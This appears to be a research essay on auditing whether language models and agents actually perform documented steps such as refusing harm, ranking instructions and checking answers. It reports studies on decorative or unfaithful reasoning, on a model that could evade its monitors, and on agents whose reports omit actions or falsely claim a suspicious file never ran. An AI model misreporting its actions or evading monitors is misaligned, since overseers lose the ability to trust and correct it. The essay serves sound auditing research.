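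The choice of examples may explain part of this disagreement. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, a researcher who compares harmful with harmless requests is also comparing refused with answered ones. The two directions are then almost identical, whatever the model does internally. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarity of 0.977 at one position in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and dismissed it for this reason. At a position where the examples overlapped less, the similarity was 0.49.

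Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment examined what refusals depend on, using pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements. It swapped hidden states within each pair at the position just before the reply and measured how far the swap moved the model along its refusal direction and along a separate direction for moral judgement. It then repeated the swap with only part of the state, either the directions that encode moral content or a single harm direction.

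| Share of the full swap's effect | Moral directions: judgement | Moral directions: refusal | Harm direction: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

In OLMo, swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after the first three. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm and not on moral content in general. In Llama, refusal depended on the moral directions about as much as judgement did. If a developer documented Llama's procedure as "if the request is harmful, refuse", the word "harmful" might therefore be too narrow, because "if the request is wrong, refuse" would fit at least as well. The result for Qwen was indeterminate.

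I would treat the conclusion about OLMo cautiously. The harm direction produced only a third of the full swap's effect on refusal, so most of that effect came from something else. The experiment used 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the main contrast between judgement and refusal includes zero. It also measured movement along an internal refusal direction instead of actual refusals, which are rare in this model (OLMo refused only about 17% of the most severe requests with harmful intent).

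The direction of a swap can matter too. At one layer of Llama, swapping harmful content into a harmless request moved the state towards refusal by 0.142, but swapping harmless content into a harmful request had no clear effect (−0.014). A tester who ran only the first swap would have recorded a pass. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to the refusal being fixed at an earlier layer.

### Tests that separate harm from its rivals

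If an auditor found a state that makes a model refuse the question about sharpening a knife, she could compare four accounts of what that state stands for.

| What the state stands for | Turn it on and ask whether the knife question could cause harm | Letter to take a confused relative's savings | History of the chemical weapons treaties | Sports question in a recipe app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | yes | on | off | off |
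| Dangerous topic | yes | off | on | off |
| Another rule forbids an answer | no | off | off | on |
| Refusal | no | on if the model refuses | on if the model refuses | on if the model refuses |

The first test is an intervention, and the other three only record the state that each request produces. The intervention separates harm from refusal but not from topic, so she also needs the recordings, which separate harm from topic. Together, the tests cover much of the information and use conditions, but whether the state can misrepresent harm depends on the standard she adopts.

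The sports question is especially useful because the documented rule tells the model to refuse it even though it is harmless. If the state is on for this question, "harmful" is probably the wrong label for the state, even if it predicted every refusal in the original test.

She should also test whether the state affects tasks that don't involve refusing. For example, she could ask the model to choose the riskier of two requests, or to write a warning label for a product. A state that represents harm should affect these answers but not translations or sums. If the state affects only refusals, she has evidence that it controls the output but not that it represents harm.

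### Which instruction wins

The rest of OpenAI's rule is about ranking instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models resolve 41 conflicts between system and user instructions about format, language and style. For example, the system message might specify JSON while the user asks for plain English. A program checks which instruction the reply followed.

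When given a single instruction, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system message and the user's message conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%. The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message to test whether the system position mattered. Three models were more likely to follow an instruction when it came from the system, two showed no real effect, and three, including Llama-3.1-8B, were less likely to follow it. The system position made GPT-OSS-20B, the only OpenAI model of the eight, 20 percentage points more likely to follow the instruction.

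The researchers then trained probes on three models' hidden states to predict which side the reply would follow. The scores weight both outcomes equally, so chance is 0.5.

| Model | Probe on hidden states | Prediction without hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The last column comes from a classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording of the messages, and which side had which instruction. This comparison matters because some instructions usually win no matter who gives them. The hidden states clearly add information, but the finding is correlational. The labels also record which instruction won, not which had more authority, so a probe could reach these scores by detecting that the model is about to write JSON. When the researchers trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another,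 its average score fell to 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in GPT-OSS, so it probably had not detected a general state for authority.

The causal evidence comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and four of the conflicts. The researchers trained a probe for each conflict, averaged the four probes' directions and added the result to the hidden state. Among replies that were not broken or repetitive, the share that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. As with the false carry step, where one direction separated the inputs and another moved the output, a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much its direction would change the output.

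One steered reply shows how little control can establish. The system message contained an instruction to write in the present tense, while the user asked for the past tense. When steered at a lower strength, the model wrote in the future tense, telling the user that he would never find a way to save money. The checking program counted this as following the system message because the reply contained no past-tense verbs. Steering had stopped the model from following the user's instruction without making it follow the system message.

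To test whether a state represents authority, an auditor would have to label authority independently of which instruction the model follows. She could swap the two instructions between the system message and the user's message, keep only the conflicts in which the reply stays the same, and check whether the state changes with the ranking. She could then turn the state on and ask the model which instruction has priority, as Zhao and colleagues asked about harm. The conversation with three levels of instructions provides another test, because a state that only makes JSON more likely would not restore the user's "Hello".

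## Whether a model that says it is checking its answer does so

Checking an answer is an easier step to test than judging harm, because whether a request counts as harmful depends partly on the standard we choose, while nobody disputes that 5 + 8 is 13. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought), and the text often contains sentences such as "Wait, let me verify that". A developer could document this as a procedure in which the model produces an answer, checks it, and revises it if the check fails.

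Let X be the question, D the draft answer, V the verdict (1 for "right", 0 for "wrong") and F the final answer. Then

$$D = p(X), \qquad V = c(X, D), \qquad F = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } V = 1,\\ r(X, D) & \text{if } V = 0,\end{cases}$$

where p produces the draft, c checks it and r revises it. A genuine check has to meet two requirements. The verdict must depend on whether the draft is right, and the final answer must depend on the verdict. A model that approves every draft fails the first. A model that notices a mistake and gives the same answer anyway fails the second.

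For the question "What is 5 + 8?", the procedure predicts the following.

| What the tester changes | Verdict | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the draft is 13) | right | 13 |
| The draft, to 16 | wrong | a revised answer, ideally 13 |
| The verdict, to "wrong" (the draft is 13) | wrong | a second attempt, probably 13 again |
| The draft, to 16, and the verdict, to "right" | right | 16 |

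The last row matters most for the second requirement. A model that works out every sum twice and ignores its verdict would answer 13 there. It would be accurate, but its verdict would have no more effect on its answer than the unused comparison has in circuit M*.

When the draft and the verdict are written text, a tester can make these changes without an alignment map by editing the words, because the model's input includes the text it has already written. But the edit changes only what the model wrote, and its hidden states may encode a different verdict.

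### A check that compares digits

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined the first requirement in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a worked solution, and the model had to complete a sentence about whether the solution was valid. A typical wrong solution read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers paired each wrong solution with a correct one, and a model scored only if it judged both correctly.

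Three of the models scored between 88% and 99% on pairs like this one, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 61%. The high scores don't establish that those models check the sum, because every error in these prompts also made two numbers in the solution disagree, and a model could notice that without doing the addition. The researchers therefore added solutions with the same error in both places.

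| Solution | Correct verdict | Do the two numbers match? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so 13 apples | valid | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | invalid | no |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | invalid | no |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | invalid | yes |

On pairs with the repeated error, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12.39% and its mathematical version, which had done best before, scored 3.37%. The best model, Phi-3-Mini, scored 40.98%. Guessing "valid" or "invalid" at random would get both halves of a pair right 25% of the time. All four models gave the correct sum every time when they had to complete an equation such as 5 + 8 themselves, but their verdicts mostly didn't use that result.

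Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdicts largely to a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier words to the current one. These "consistency heads" respond when the digits of the two numbers match. The researchers gave six of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B the attention patterns from a prompt with only one of the two errors, and the model became much better at rejecting the repeated error. However, they multiplied those patterns by 3.1, so the experiment is better evidence that the heads can control the verdict than that they normally do so by themselves.

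The models seem to compute the sum too late for the check. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, while linear probes could generally read the correct sum only from higher layers. Phi-3-Mini was the exception. Its middle layers already held useful information, and it also caught the most repeated errors. Four models are too few to establish that the two are connected, but a further experiment supports the link. When the researchers added a hidden state from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B to layer 1, its accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%, which apparently means percentage points.

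These were small models that had to give a verdict immediately. A model that first writes out "5 + 8 = 13" again can compare the correct number with the one in its draft. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on verification, and that the training also helped them find and correct errors while they were still reasoning.

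### Three attention heads behind "this works"

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the verdict clearly affects what the model does next. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model writes one attempt after another, marking each failed one "not 28". When it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, it writes "this works", stops searching and gives that as its answer.

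The researchers looked for attention heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had found a solution. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads. They switched these heads off on 300 problems that the model had solved and confirmed. In nearly every case, the model marked the correct solution as wrong and kept searching. Switching off three of the heads was almost as effective.

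The model had the right solution in its text but didn't give it as the answer, so the second requirement holds here. Lee and colleagues could also reverse the verdict the other way. They added a direction taken from a probe to the model's hidden state, and the model announced a solution when it had not found one, which resembles the last row of the first table. They give individual examples of this but no success rate.

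The heads look up the target so that the model can compare it with the number it has just written, which is a narrower check than whether the solution is right. In the researchers' printed example, the first attempt reads "40 - 14 - 20 = 10 - 20 = -10 (not 28)". The verdict is correct, but the arithmetic is wrong, since 40 − 14 is 26 and the result should be 6. An error that happened to produce 28 would probably pass. The consistency heads have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues call checking against a given answer context-based verification, and point out that most reasoning tasks don't supply one.

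The check was also harder to disable in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. When the researchers switched off 351 of its 1,920 heads, the model usually rejected the correct solution at first but then corrected itself, in one case by writing "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It apparently had another way to reach the verdict. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the full mechanism even in the small model, where other ways of selecting heads led to different sets that also disabled the check. An auditor who switches off one set and sees no lasting effect therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't check.

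### How often checking changes the answer

In ordinary use, models rarely change an answer after checking it. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer. More than 90% of their reflections confirmed the existing answer, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections concerned formatting.

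These figures look worse than they are, because a perfect checker would confirm every correct answer. If a model gets 95 of 100 answers right on the first attempt, a perfect checker will confirm those 95 and can correct at most five. An auditor needs to know what share of wrong answers the check rejects, and what share of right answers it rejects by mistake. The 90% in *First Try Matters* combines reflections that confirmed right answers with reflections that repeated wrong ones, and only the second group counts against the models.

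Checks on intermediate steps seem more useful. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) looked at places where a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it. The share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%, and models used the corrected steps to derive a correct final answer more often than they used the original ones (20% against 5%). These cases all include a correction, so we can't tell from them how many errors the model missed.

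### Steps that make no difference to the answer

Jiachen Zhao, who led the work on separating harm from refusal, also studied which written steps a model uses. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, changed the numbers in a step by between 1 and 3, cut the reasoning off at that point and asked for the answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If P(context, step) is the probability that the model gives its original final answer, the step's True-Thinking Score is

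$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(\text{intact},\text{intact})-P(\text{intact},\text{altered})\big| + \big|P(\text{altered},\text{intact})-P(\text{altered},\text{altered})\big|\Big).$$

Suppose a model solves 3x + 2 = 14, gets 4, and checks it by writing "3 · 4 + 2 = 14". To use invented probabilities, altering the check lowers the probability that the model answers 4 from 0.99 to 0.98 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.70 to 0.20 when they are altered too. The check's score is the average of these two differences, ½(0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. A step that made no difference in either context would score 0, and the researchers call steps with very low scores decorative.

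Decorative steps were common in recent large models working on a set of competition problems.

| Model | Steps scoring 0.005 or less |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | nearly 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | about 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | nearly 30% |

Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps. Most decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In a geometry problem, one model calculated a length of 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute this more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005.

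However, a low score doesn't prove that a check is fake. Under the documented procedure, a check that approves the draft leaves the answer unchanged, so we should expect little change when a tester garbles a check on a correct draft. The first half of the score is therefore a poor test of checks that confirm an answer. The second half is a better test, because the earlier steps now point to a wrong answer and the check could restore the right one. But when two passages give conflicting numbers, there may be reasons to rely on the longer one. The score also covers only the written text, and the model could have checked the length internally before it wrote the first "4.14".

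Zhao and colleagues tested the second requirement more directly. They collected cases in which the earlier steps contained errors and the written check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer, so the answer didn't depend on the check. They computed a direction that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones and added it to the hidden states of the check. When they did this in the best layer, the model gave the right answer in about 51% of these cases. In a related experiment on whether a model follows an altered step, adding this direction changed 49.8% of one model's answers, compared with 2.0% for a random direction.

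This result shows that a model can write a correct check and fail to act on it, and that changing its hidden states can make it act on the check. It doesn't show how often models fail this way in practice, because the researchers created the errors themselves and selected cases where the model failed.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

Another approach is to find when the model settles on an answer and see how much it writes afterwards. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this with nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they converted the hidden states into probabilities for the next word and recorded whether the correct answer had a probability above 30%. They compared this with whether the text had reached the answer. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

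Most of the mismatches Li and colleagues counted (58.0%) were steps during which the probability hardly moved. In 314 problems with such steps, the answer the model had settled on never changed during any of them. This partly follows from the definition of these steps, which requires the probability to stay nearly constant. In a second, more independent test, they replaced the text of such steps with other text, and accuracy changed by only 0.002.

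The measure tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it doesn't show when a model has settled on a wrong one, which is when checking matters most.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference between easy and hard questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mostly require recall, probes could read the final answer from the hidden states long before a monitor could infer it from the text. On difficult science questions, the written reasoning looked more genuine. Backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large shift in the expected answer. A sentence that begins with "Wait" can therefore accompany a real shift, but this finding concerns whole responses and doesn't show that a particular sentence caused the shift.

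Neither paper establishes whether a check took place. The documented procedure requires the model to produce a draft before checking it, so a genuine check of a correct answer would also appear as text that continues after the answer has stopped changing. Planting an error in the draft can distinguish a genuine check from text that only claims to be one, because a model that is checking should respond to the error.

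### How a model describes its own addition

The explanation a model gives after answering is weaker evidence than the reasoning it writes beforehand. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. The sentence made models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models mentioned the sentence as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

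A model can also describe a procedure that it didn't use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers and compares this with the model's own account. The model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the traced computation worked differently. Presumably the model had learned to explain addition from texts written for people, and had learned to do addition separately. An auditor who believed the explanation might look for a carry step and find something that looks like one, as with the false carry step in Llama.

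Lindsey and colleagues traced the network's computation indirectly, using transcoders, which are simpler substitutes trained to reproduce the outputs of parts of the network with only a few units active at a time. This is a weakness of the method because, as Olah (2025) warns in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, such a substitute can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism.

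Olah's example is a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Every output depends only on its own input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Trained on random lists, a transcoder learned this mechanism. Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that recognises p and produces all of its outputs at once, of the form

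$$y = p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2 (invented values) and no other unit is active. On p, the unit's input is 3 − 2 = 1, so its first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If we lower the third input to 0.5, the unit's input falls to 0.5 and the outputs become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whereas the original network would give (1, 1, 0.5). Someone who studied only the substitute would conclude that the third input affects the first output, but in the original network it does not.

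Such units formed when the data contained enough repetition and the training rewarded having few active units. Olah removed this one by also training the transcoder to match how sensitive each of the original network's outputs is to each input. He calls the note very preliminary. He also says that a transcoder replaces the network one step at a time, which limits how far its mechanism can depart from the original.

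The toy example shows why an auditor who has traced a check through a substitute should repeat the important interventions on the original network, for instance by altering the draft there and seeing whether the verdict changes. It is not evidence that the addition finding is wrong.

### How far the written reasoning can be relied on

Developers read their models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI has become less confident that this will keep working. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. OpenAI says in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly on tasks that need less reasoning. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which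 the model was told to evade the monitors, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text.

Monitorability is whether a reader can spot certain behaviour from a model's reasoning, so a model could score well on it and still write decorative checks. But poor monitorability and decorative checks may grow together. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about Astra's looped design, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly. They feared other companies would extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. If a model does its checking in hidden states, an auditor who can only edit its text will miss much of it.

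For now, a model's written reasoning is still useful to an auditor who experiments with it. Whether the model writes "I have verified this" is only weak evidence of whether a check ran. A visible correction is stronger evidence, especially if the final answer changes with it. The best evidence comes from planting errors in the reasoning, including mistakes that are repeated consistently, such as "5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples".

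Suppose a tester plants errors in 100 drafts and leaves another 100 correct. If the model rejects 80 of the wrong drafts and 5 of the correct ones, its verdict depends on whether the draft is correct. If it rejects 12 of the wrong drafts and 10 of the correct ones, its verdict hardly depends on that. The tester can then change the verdict on the wrong drafts to "right" and count how often the model keeps the wrong answer. If the model still corrects all of them, its final answers don't depend on the verdict.

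The checking would be easier to verify if ordinary code did it, for example by sending each sum to a calculator and rejecting any draft that doesn't match the result.

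## An audit of a deployed companion agent against its logs and source code

When ordinary code carries out a step, an auditor can read the instruction and check a log to see whether it ran. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) did this for Lita, a companion agent they had built. An agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its replies. Companion agents chat with people for weeks and make claims such as "I remember" or "talking with you has changed me".

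Lita ran in the workplace chat program Slack for about a month, with nine of the researchers' colleagues as users. An open-weight language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, wrote its messages. Ordinary software around the model managed three layers of lasting memory:

- up to 100 facts about each user
- a "user model" of each person's habits, with at most three observations on each of four dimensions
- a "self-narrative" of up to 50 notes about what Lita had noticed about itself.

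Each entry in the last two layers started with a confidence of 0.3. The code was supposed to compare every new entry with the stored ones. If the new entry matched a stored one, the code would raise the stored entry's confidence by 0.1 instead of saving a duplicate. If it contradicted a stored one, the code would lower that entry's confidence by 0.15. The entries with the highest confidence went into the model's prompt, and when the store was full, the code dropped the entry with the lowest confidence.

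### Four inputs, five steps and three verdicts

The audit uses the agent's description of itself, its users' judgements of that description, the log of everything the agent wrote to memory, and the deployed source code.

1. Turn the self-description into separate claims that someone can test.
2. For each claim, work out which mechanism should make it true and where the evidence would be.
3. Compare the users' judgements with the logs and the code.
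4. If a mechanism did not run, replay the recorded entries to estimate what it would have done. This step is optional.
5. Report each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, with a reason for every unresolved one.

The first step, condensing the agent's self-narrative into statements, can alter the claim. For Lita, another language model produced seven statements, which the first author revised. One statement, that Lita feels itself changing and growing through its conversations, summarized 33 notes that each described a small change.

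### A comparison that could never find a match

| Memory layer | Entries written | Entries kept | Did the code build on earlier entries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 253 | 253 | yes |
| User model | 402 | 106 | no |
| Self-narrative | 184 | 50 | no |

The code split each entry into words at the spaces and counted two entries as a match if they shared at least three words. Lita's entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words, so the code treated each entry as a single word. Two entries could therefore share at most one word, and even identical entries would not have matched.

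Every entry therefore kept its confidence of 0.3, so ranking by confidence had no effect. A full store dropped its oldest entry, and each prompt included the eight oldest remaining self-narrative notes instead of the eight best supported. The design also included a weekly summary of the self-narrative and a routine for removing low-confidence entries, but nothing in the deployed program called either.

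The user model lost 73.6% of its observations, and the heaviest users lost the largest share. It kept 12 of 61 observations for the participant who talked most and 10 of 15 for the one who talked least. Much of this loss follows from the size of the store, which holds three observations on each of four dimensions, or 12 per participant. A working comparison would have merged duplicates and kept better-supported entries, but it could not have kept more than 12.

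Participants could ask for a list of what Lita had stored about them but could not see what the code had discarded. The first author twice used copies of the self-narrative to prepare the questionnaire, four months before the audit revealed the failure.

### The verdicts on Lita's claims

The percentages below give the average rating as a share of the scale's range.

| Claim | Users' judgement | Logs and code | Verdict |
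|---|---|---|---|
| Lita remembered past conversations | 66.7% | all 253 facts kept, 39 of them retrieved more than once | supported |
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | words about sound in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated, against 3.5% of users' messages | supported as a tendency in its behaviour |
| Lita understood my interests | 50.0% | most observations discarded, confidence never changed | designed mechanism contradicted, understanding unresolved |
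| Conversations changed Lita | 1 of 9 agreed | merging and weekly summary never ran | designed mechanism contradicted, change unresolved |
| Lita finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | not audited | unresolved |

The audit contradicted two mechanisms but did not settle the broader claims. Lita still used the observations it had kept, so it may have understood some of its users' interests. The records would have contradicted its documentation if the documentation had said "repeated observations gain confidence".

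The study covered one model, one language and nine users, all colleagues of the researchers. Seven of them usually chatted for less than five minutes at a time. The questionnaire was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa could not check whether users rated Lita's memory lower when it had discarded more of their observations. These limits affect conclusions about what users believed, but the finding that the comparison never worked rests on the code and 586 logged entries.

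### Why this differs from testing weights

An auditor looking for H, the judgement of harm, in a network has to guess where it is, choose which alignment maps to allow and rule out false matches. Lita's comparison avoids these problems because its procedure is software around the model. A programmer named the step, and the log records the confidence it was supposed to change.

The auditor needs both the log and the source code. The comparison looks reasonable to someone reading only the code, and it could work in English. Without the code, the 586 log entries with a confidence of 0.3 could mean that Lita never made the same observation twice. The auditor can also run the code on a test case, for example by storing one observation twice and checking whether its confidence rises to 0.4.

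A similar fault affected a much larger product in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to the software around its coding agent. The new code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Reviewers can therefore miss a fault when they read the code, but a log of each deletion would have shown that the step ran too often.

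The log has to come from the software, not the agent's own account. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is inevitable when a typical session has 59 actions, but reports can also be false. In a trial described in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), an agent reported that a suspicious file had never run, while independent records showed 19 executions. Even a good log is incomplete, since *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes each entry as only "a partial observation" of the steps.

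### Steps that the code leaves to a model

Before Lita sent an unprompted message, the code passed the proposed message to a separate language-model call that could block it. The call had a list of reasons to block a message, such as three unanswered messages in a row or a theme that Lita had raised in its last five messages. The code ran this check on 57,038 candidates, and Lita sent only 441 unprompted messages. The repeated-theme rule alone applied to 62.6% of the candidates, yet two participants complained that Lita kept returning to the same topics.

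An auditor can confirm from the log that the brake ran and what it returned. She can also check some of its reasons by counting, for example, the unanswered messages. But she can't tell from the log whether two messages had the same theme, because the code has the model decide that and the log records only the model's answer.

Ikeda and Ishikawa encountered this problem when they replaced the broken comparison with a language model and replayed the self-narrative. When the model had to decide whether two notes recorded the same specific realisation, it merged one of the 184 entries. When it had to decide whether the second note added anything new about Lita, it merged 47. Two of the researchers judged 100 pairs using the second wording and agreed on 58, hardly better than chance.

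If the developers repaired Lita this way and documented the step as "merge redundant notes", the log would record each merge. But it would be as hard to establish whether the model had judged redundancy as it is to establish whether a model judges harm. The auditor would have to plant redundant and distinct notes, or test the model's internal states. She would also need a standard for "redundant" that people can apply consistently.

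### Testing custom instructions from outside

An outside auditor usually has neither logs nor source code, but she can still test whether a system follows instructions that affect its replies. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) automates this for custom instructions, the standing requests that users save for a chatbot. The tool gives an instruction to the target model and uses a second model, GPT-5 Mini, as the auditor. The auditor model starts conversations, adapts its questions to the replies and flags apparent violations for people to review. It can make up to 20 such moves per instruction.

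The researchers kept 65 of 115 instructions that people had shared on Reddit, choosing those that concerned finding or presenting information. The target was GPT-5 Chat. The auditor model flagged 84.6% of the instructions at least once, but two human annotators both confirmed a violation in only 22.2% of the flagged conversations, and at least one did in 48.1%. The paper reports 61% agreement between the annotators, although the agreement calculated from these figures is about 74%.

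Some confirmed violations involved complicated instructions, such as one that asked for short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others. Other flags were false alarms that the auditor model had caused. It tested an instruction to use Australian spelling by asking the target to reproduce American spellings exactly, and the target did so. In another conversation, it asked for three paragraphs despite a standing instruction to be concise. If both count as instructions from the same user, the later one takes precedence under OpenAI's documented rule, so a flag there could penalise the target for following the procedure.

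Offscript is useful for finding possible violations if people check them. Clark and colleagues did not measure how many violations it misses, so an instruction with no flags may still have been violated. The tool also tests only behaviour, so it could catch Lita using a word that its instructions ban, but could not detect that a memory routine never runs.

### Testing which model a vendor serves

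The results of any outside test apply to the model that answered, which may not be the one the vendor names. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from 31 commercial services with replies from the Llama models they claimed to offer, and replies from 11 of the services differed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that this test had less than a 20% chance of detecting compressed copies of smaller models, and that differences in serving software could produce false results.

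Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, use very short replies. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model that reveals its probabilities, but only ordinary text from the vendor. She sends 12 fixed prompts, each asking for a random choice among a few digits, and repeats each one 50 times. She then measures how far the vendor's answers depart from the trusted copy's probabilities. Before corrections for small samples, the measure for one prompt is

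$$K = \sum_i \theta_i \log\frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i},$$

where π is the trusted copy's probability for an answer and θ is the vendor's share of that answer. Suppose the trusted copy picks "1" with probability 0.7 and "2" with probability 0.3, but the vendor returns each 25 times. Then K = 0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. If the vendor had returned "1" 35 times, K would be 0. The test averages the corrected values over the 12 prompts and compares the result with what chance would produce.

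Wu and colleagues tested seven routes to DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also ran 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench on each.

| Route | Departure from the trusted copy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's official service | −0.0007 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra | 0.1185 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.1250 | 37.1% |
| Ark | 0.1591 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.1875 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.2950 | 58.4% |
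| Aliyun | 0.5704 | 50.6% |

The official service passed and all six others failed. Sending 600 requests to one route cost about a third of a cent at the prices the researchers recorded. A second part of the test scores 20 longer texts per route to look for occasional large departures, which may not show up in an average. DigitalOcean had the largest departures.

A failed test doesn't establish that a vendor cheated or that its service is worse. DeepInfra disclosed that it used a lower numerical precision, and two of the failing routes solved more tasks than the official service. A failure could come from a different model, precision or serving software, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. A pass isn't conclusive either, because a vendor that recognises the test prompts could send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one.

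### When the deployed copy is not the tested one

A structural test examines the activations produced by one set of weights. The alignment map that locates H was fitted to those activations, and the same direction may have a different effect in a copy with different weights. Vendors often serve a quantized copy, with weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Lita ran on a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-Next-80B, so an auditor who tested the full-precision model would have examined different weights.

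*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measures how rounding affects a model's internal features. It uses a tool that splits hidden states into thousands of mostly inactive components. A feature "survived" if its activity before rounding and its activity after rounding, on the same text, had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

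| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text better, although nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. An auditor who checked only output quality would have missed the change. The features that did not count as surviving at 6 bits were degraded but not lost, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful methods reduce the error.

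Evidence on the refusal direction is less alarming. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) compared this direction in full-precision and rounded copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The similarity was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 (an angle of about 15 degrees) at 4 bits. Sampling alone causes some difference, but two estimates from separate halves of the prompts had a higher average similarity, 0.9803, within the 4-bit copy, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) found similarities of 0.945 to 0.990 for a 4-bit format and concluded that such directions survive.

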